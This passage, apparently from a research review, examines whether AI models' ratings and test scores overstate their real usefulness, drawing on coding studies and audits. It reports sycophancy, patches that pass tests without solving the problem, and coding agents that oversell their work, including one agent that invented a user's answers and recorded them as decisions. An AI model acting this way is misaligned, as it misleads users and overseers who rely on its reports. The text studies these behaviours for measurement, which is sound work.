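People may also check less as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes, and might stop checking once it is right often enough. This is reporting rather than a measurement, but the effect would be important. If someone checks half the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and catches every error in that half, ten errors per 100 answers get through. If they check nothing from a model that is right 95% of the time, only five get through, but the false approval rate doubles from 50% to 100%.

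Timed experiments such as Wen and colleagues' would miss how trust affects the gap, because they pay people to check every output and hide which model wrote it. This makes the comparison of outputs fair, but to measure the effect of trust, researchers would have to let people see which model they are using and decide when to check.

### Errors further into a long answer

People may be most likely to trust a long answer when it begins well. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that larger models begin more accurately but get worse faster as the answer goes on. He tested 11 models from three families on prompts requiring long factual answers, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. No people rated the answers, so the study measures only accuracy.

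The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on one of his three benchmarks. The first two columns of percentages are his estimates. The others are calculated from them and are approximate, because he estimated the starting rate and the rise with different statistical models.

| Parameters | False claims at start | Relative rise by end | False claims at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
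| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The relative rise in the share of false claims from the start of an answer to the end is 11 times as large for the largest model as for the smallest. But the largest model still has a far smaller share of false claims at the end of its answers than the smallest has at the start. In percentage points, the rise has no clear upward trend beyond 1.7 billion parameters. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from a benchmark of biographies where the 1.7-billion-parameter model already got about 90% of its opening claims wrong, so it had little room to get worse.

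The evidence that false claims lead to more false claims is stronger. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, about 74% of claims were false after a true claim and 80% after a false one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 29% and 50%. This could happen simply because some topics are harder than others, so Chakrabarti tested for a causal effect by using a stronger model to steer the choice of words after the first false claim. This removed 35–74% of later false claims, which suggests that hard topics aren't the whole explanation.

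At 32 billion parameters, false claims are about 2.5 times as common at the end of an answer as at the start, compared with 1.1 times at 0.6 billion. A reader who checks only the opening would therefore underestimate how often the larger model makes false claims. If readers check less carefully after a good opening, their false approval rate could rise with model size, but this would need to be tested with people.

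A related problem affects semantic entropy, an automated detector that measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. A high value suggests a guess. On the first false claim in a run, semantic entropy averaged 0.365 for the smallest model and 0.255 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and it was lower still on the false claims that followed. A detector with a fixed threshold would probably miss more of the larger model's errors. But true claims may also have lower values in larger models, so adjusting the threshold for each model could help.

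### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, exploits mistakes that users have already made. Suppose a user is wrong about 20 of 100 questions and approves only answers that match their beliefs, while the model knows every answer. The formula for a student model copying its supervisor's errors gives a gap of minus 20 points if the model always corrects the user and plus 20 if it always agrees. A sycophancy rate measures only the share of the user's errors that the model repeats. To calculate the gap, we also need to know how often users are wrong and whether they approve of answers that agree with them.

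The best-known early trend supports the exploitation view. As Chakrabarti notes, Perez and colleagues (first published in 2022) found that sycophancy increased with model size and with RLHF. But a larger model may be better at inferring what the user believes, so it could agree more often without a stronger tendency to please. Also, agreeing with a user about taste or politics isn't an error in the way that agreeing with a false date is. Later work by Sharma and colleagues, which *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) summarises, found sycophancy in RLHF-trained models from several families, on tasks from factual questions to ethical reasoning. This shows how widespread sycophancy is, but not whether it grows with capability.

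In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too sycophantic. The update was a new version of an existing model, so a jump in capability is unlikely to explain the sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has already given deployed systems incentives to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than from annotators, whom developers recruit to judge responses. Users may reward an answer for agreeing with them, while a developer can tell annotators to check the facts.

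Incidents like this also make later trends harder to interpret. If the system card for a new model (the report its developer publishes at release) gives a lower sycophancy rate than the previous model's, the new model may be better at inferring that users want the truth. But the developer may have trained it specifically against sycophancy, or the model may have learned to detect the test.

Targeted training can also work better on more capable models. According to Chakrabarti, early research found that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they imitated human misconceptions. But Bai and colleagues' training on human preferences improved larger models' scores on that test more than smaller models' scores.

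A developer could look for the same pattern in sycophancy by giving models of several sizes identical training against it, then testing them on forms of flattery the training didn't cover. If the larger models improved more on those, that would support the intent view, because they would have learned from a few examples what users want. If no model improved, the training would have taught the models only which kinds of flattery to avoid.

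## Whether usefulness at work keeps pace with scores and self-reports

People who use AI models at work eventually learn whether colleagues will accept the output and whether it saved time, which a quick rating can't measure. Programming offers some of the best evidence, because software projects record what happens to each piece of code.

### Code that passes its tests but not human review

In a March 2026 study, METR asked whether open-source projects would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for three projects. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and METR didn't tell the maintainers who or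 what had written each one. In this study, the test results are the ratings, and the maintainers' decisions stand in for actual helpfulness.

Maintainers are raters too, so METR checked how strict they were by also giving them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The corrected score equals the true share of good patches if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches, whether a human or a model wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the corrected scores are too high.

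The table shows how far the test scores exceeded the maintainers' scores, in percentage points. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Average difference | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| All patches, corrected for strictness | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All patches, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn project | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
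| Sphinx project | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest project | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

The average difference of 24.2 points is about nine times its standard error, and it is clear in all three projects. The correction relies on only 47 human-written patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, but even across that range the difference would be between about 16 and 29 points.

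A stricter rater can also greatly lower an estimate of capability. When graded by tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but that task length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work.

These results apply to first attempts, because the models could not revise their patches after feedback as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks.

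The difference between passing tests and being ready to merge may be larger for bigger tasks. An earlier study by METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the patches METR reviewed were ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. But METR's own staff did the earlier reviews, and the sample was tiny.

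### Whether the difference is growing

The difference in METR's main comparison widened by 9.6 points a year, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. Much of the widening depends on GPT-5, which wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. Without GPT-5, the estimate falls to 4.1 points a year, and the data fit anything from rapid narrowing to rapid widening. On scikit-learn the difference narrowed, though that could also be chance. These trends are measured against release dates, which are a weak proxy for capability.

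The uncorrected figures show a statistically clear widening, but this doesn't mean that passing patches got worse. METR's figures imply that the test score averaged about 58% and rose by 28 points a year, while the corrected maintainers' score averaged about 33% and rose by 18. On average, about 58% of the patches that passed the tests were acceptable to maintainers. If that share had been the same for every model, the gap between the two scores would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did.

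The same assumption implies that the false approval rate rose sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. If 58% of the passing patches were acceptable in both cases, about 16% of the older model's unacceptable patches passed the tests, compared with about 45% of the newer model's. This could happen simply because patches that once failed the tests now pass them but still fall short of the maintainers' standards.

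METR's breakdown of the rejections partly fits this explanation. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only poor code quality, which is progress for the user. The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet is more worrying, because more patches passed the tests without solving the problem. The rejections don't show whether these were honest mistakes or deliberate shortcuts.

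### Feeling faster and being faster

A patch that needs revision can still save its user time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saved time for 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

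The developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The rating here is the developers' estimate of how much AI helped, and the reference is the time they recorded for each task.

That trial is out of date because the tools have changed so much. It also tested only one generation of them, so it couldn't show a trend. METR (2026) reports on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the original developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new ones, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

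METR doesn't trust these figures much, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

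The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones for which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

The original developers' estimated speedup is now close to the 20% they wrongly believed they had in early 2025, but this doesn't show that the gap has closed, because their beliefs may have risen too. METR says that some developers report very high speedups and that such reports can be quite unreliable, but it gives no average to compare with the earlier 20%.

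METR is considering several new designs, including shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but this would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

### Twice the output, with less review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output per engineer. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that reviewers have accepted into the shared code. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Because some of this growth may have had other causes, He and colleagues adjusted for company-wide changes in each month, and they estimate that AI use increased a developer's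 output by a factor of about 1.46.

The rating here is the reviewers' decision to merge, and the best available evidence of actual quality is how often the company later had to undo or repair the code. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, while the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The data on reversals and bug fixes are reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

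However, the review process had changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while approvals without comment stayed at about 50%. The share covered by automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. If reviewers are looking less closely, a fairly steady merge rate is weaker evidence that the work is still as useful.

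Reversals also depend on human attention, because someone has to notice a fault before the change can be undone. If people read less of the code, both the rating and the reference can miss the same faults. These figures would also miss faults that appear only after a year or that make the code harder to change.

The decline in review probably extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines of code roughly halved from early 2024, even on pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the comment rate would also fall if changes became longer and needed less discussion per line.

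The company's developers gained access to three new generations of Claude during the study, but the study has no record of which model each developer used. Each release also coincided with a rapid rise in AI use. When He and colleagues tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The study therefore can't show how the gap changes with capability.

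### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers and matches each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete increased the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to about 180%.

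Finished software grew much less than commits did. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. If we take commits as the apparent benefit and releases as the actual one, the gap was about 30 percentage points for autocomplete and 150 for all three. This isn't a clean comparison by capability, because the newer tools differ in how independently they work as well as in how capable their models are.

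A bigger problem is that the difference could grow even if every line of code were perfect, because people still have to review it and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single step and equal weights:

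output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code while effort stays the same raises output by about 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The study is good evidence that measures of coding activity overstate the benefit of AI, but it provides little evidence about whether reviewers approve more bad code.

Customer use is a closer measure of actual helpfulness. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

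### What agents report about their own work

Busy users often rely on an agent's own account of what it did. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an audit of 8,600 real coding sessions. An AI judge compared what agents told users with the evidence in the session records. Transluce counted a report as overselling if it would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported, and if an accurate report would have been easy to give.

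Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. In one case, an agent tried 16 times to ask the user a question, but a faulty tool returned nothing each time. The agent invented the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions, and the user then asked where the answers had come from.

The 1.8% includes only blatant cases and those with serious consequences, so it isn't the full gap between reported and actual success. The judge was Claude Opus 5, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenged its severe verdicts. These challenges should reduce false alarms but can't recover cases the judge missed. Transluce found misleading omissions especially hard to spot.

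The audit covers several models, but Transluce warns against comparing them because people used them for different work. The kind of work may matter a lot. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, inspired the audit. He notes that he often gives AI very difficult tasks that are hard to check, which probably makes such behaviour more common and more visible.

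*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a trend, with 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. It looks at breakdowns that led a developer to object or correct the agent. The rate of these breakdowns fell over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports by the agent grew.

False reports can become less common even as the share of breakdowns that involve them grows. If breakdowns fall from 100 to 60 per 100 sessions while the share with false reports rises from 20% to 30%, false reports fall from 20 to 18. But the method counts only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so the true rate of false reports could have risen. Most of the records also don't identify the model, so the trend measures change over time rather than with capability.

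### How to measure a trend

To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same comparison with several generations of models. Every six months, say, they could take fresh tasks from working projects and give each task to the newest models and to a few older ones that they test every time. *SWE-chat*, one of the collections that Transluce and Tang and colleagues used, could supply tasks because it continually adds sessions from public projects. But only one system answered each prompt in it, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* page notes, so researchers would have to restore each project to its earlier state and run the other models there.

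For each output, the researchers would record the test result, the agent's own report and a user's quick verdict. Experts with no time limit would then review the work without knowing which model produced it, and some months later the researchers would check whether anyone had needed to repair it. Some tasks should stay the same from round to round, while others should get harder as models improve.

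The researchers would also need to detect changes in the raters. They could include the same set of old patches in every round, some good and some with known faults, and have different reviewers from the same pool judge them. If reviewers approved 20% of the faulty patches in the first round and 35% in the third, they would have become more lenient, regardless of any change in the models. Figures from He and colleagues suggest this could easily happen.

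Such a study wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a widening of 9.6 points a year, METR's maintainer study would have needed a standard error of about 3.4 points instead of 5.5. That would take roughly 245 problems instead of 95, or the same number of patches from models released over about two years instead of 15 months. A longer series with more models would be better, because extra problems can't correct for an unusual model such as GPT-5.

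To measure time saved, researchers could randomly give each developer an older or a newer model every week, then ask how much time they thought it saved. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should reduce the reluctance that spoiled METR's follow-up, although developers might still refuse a model several years old. The results would show only how much the newer model adds, not the total benefit of AI. But if developers thought the newer model saved them an extra hour a day and their records showed an extra ten minutes, the gap between perceived and actual help would have grown by 50 minutes.
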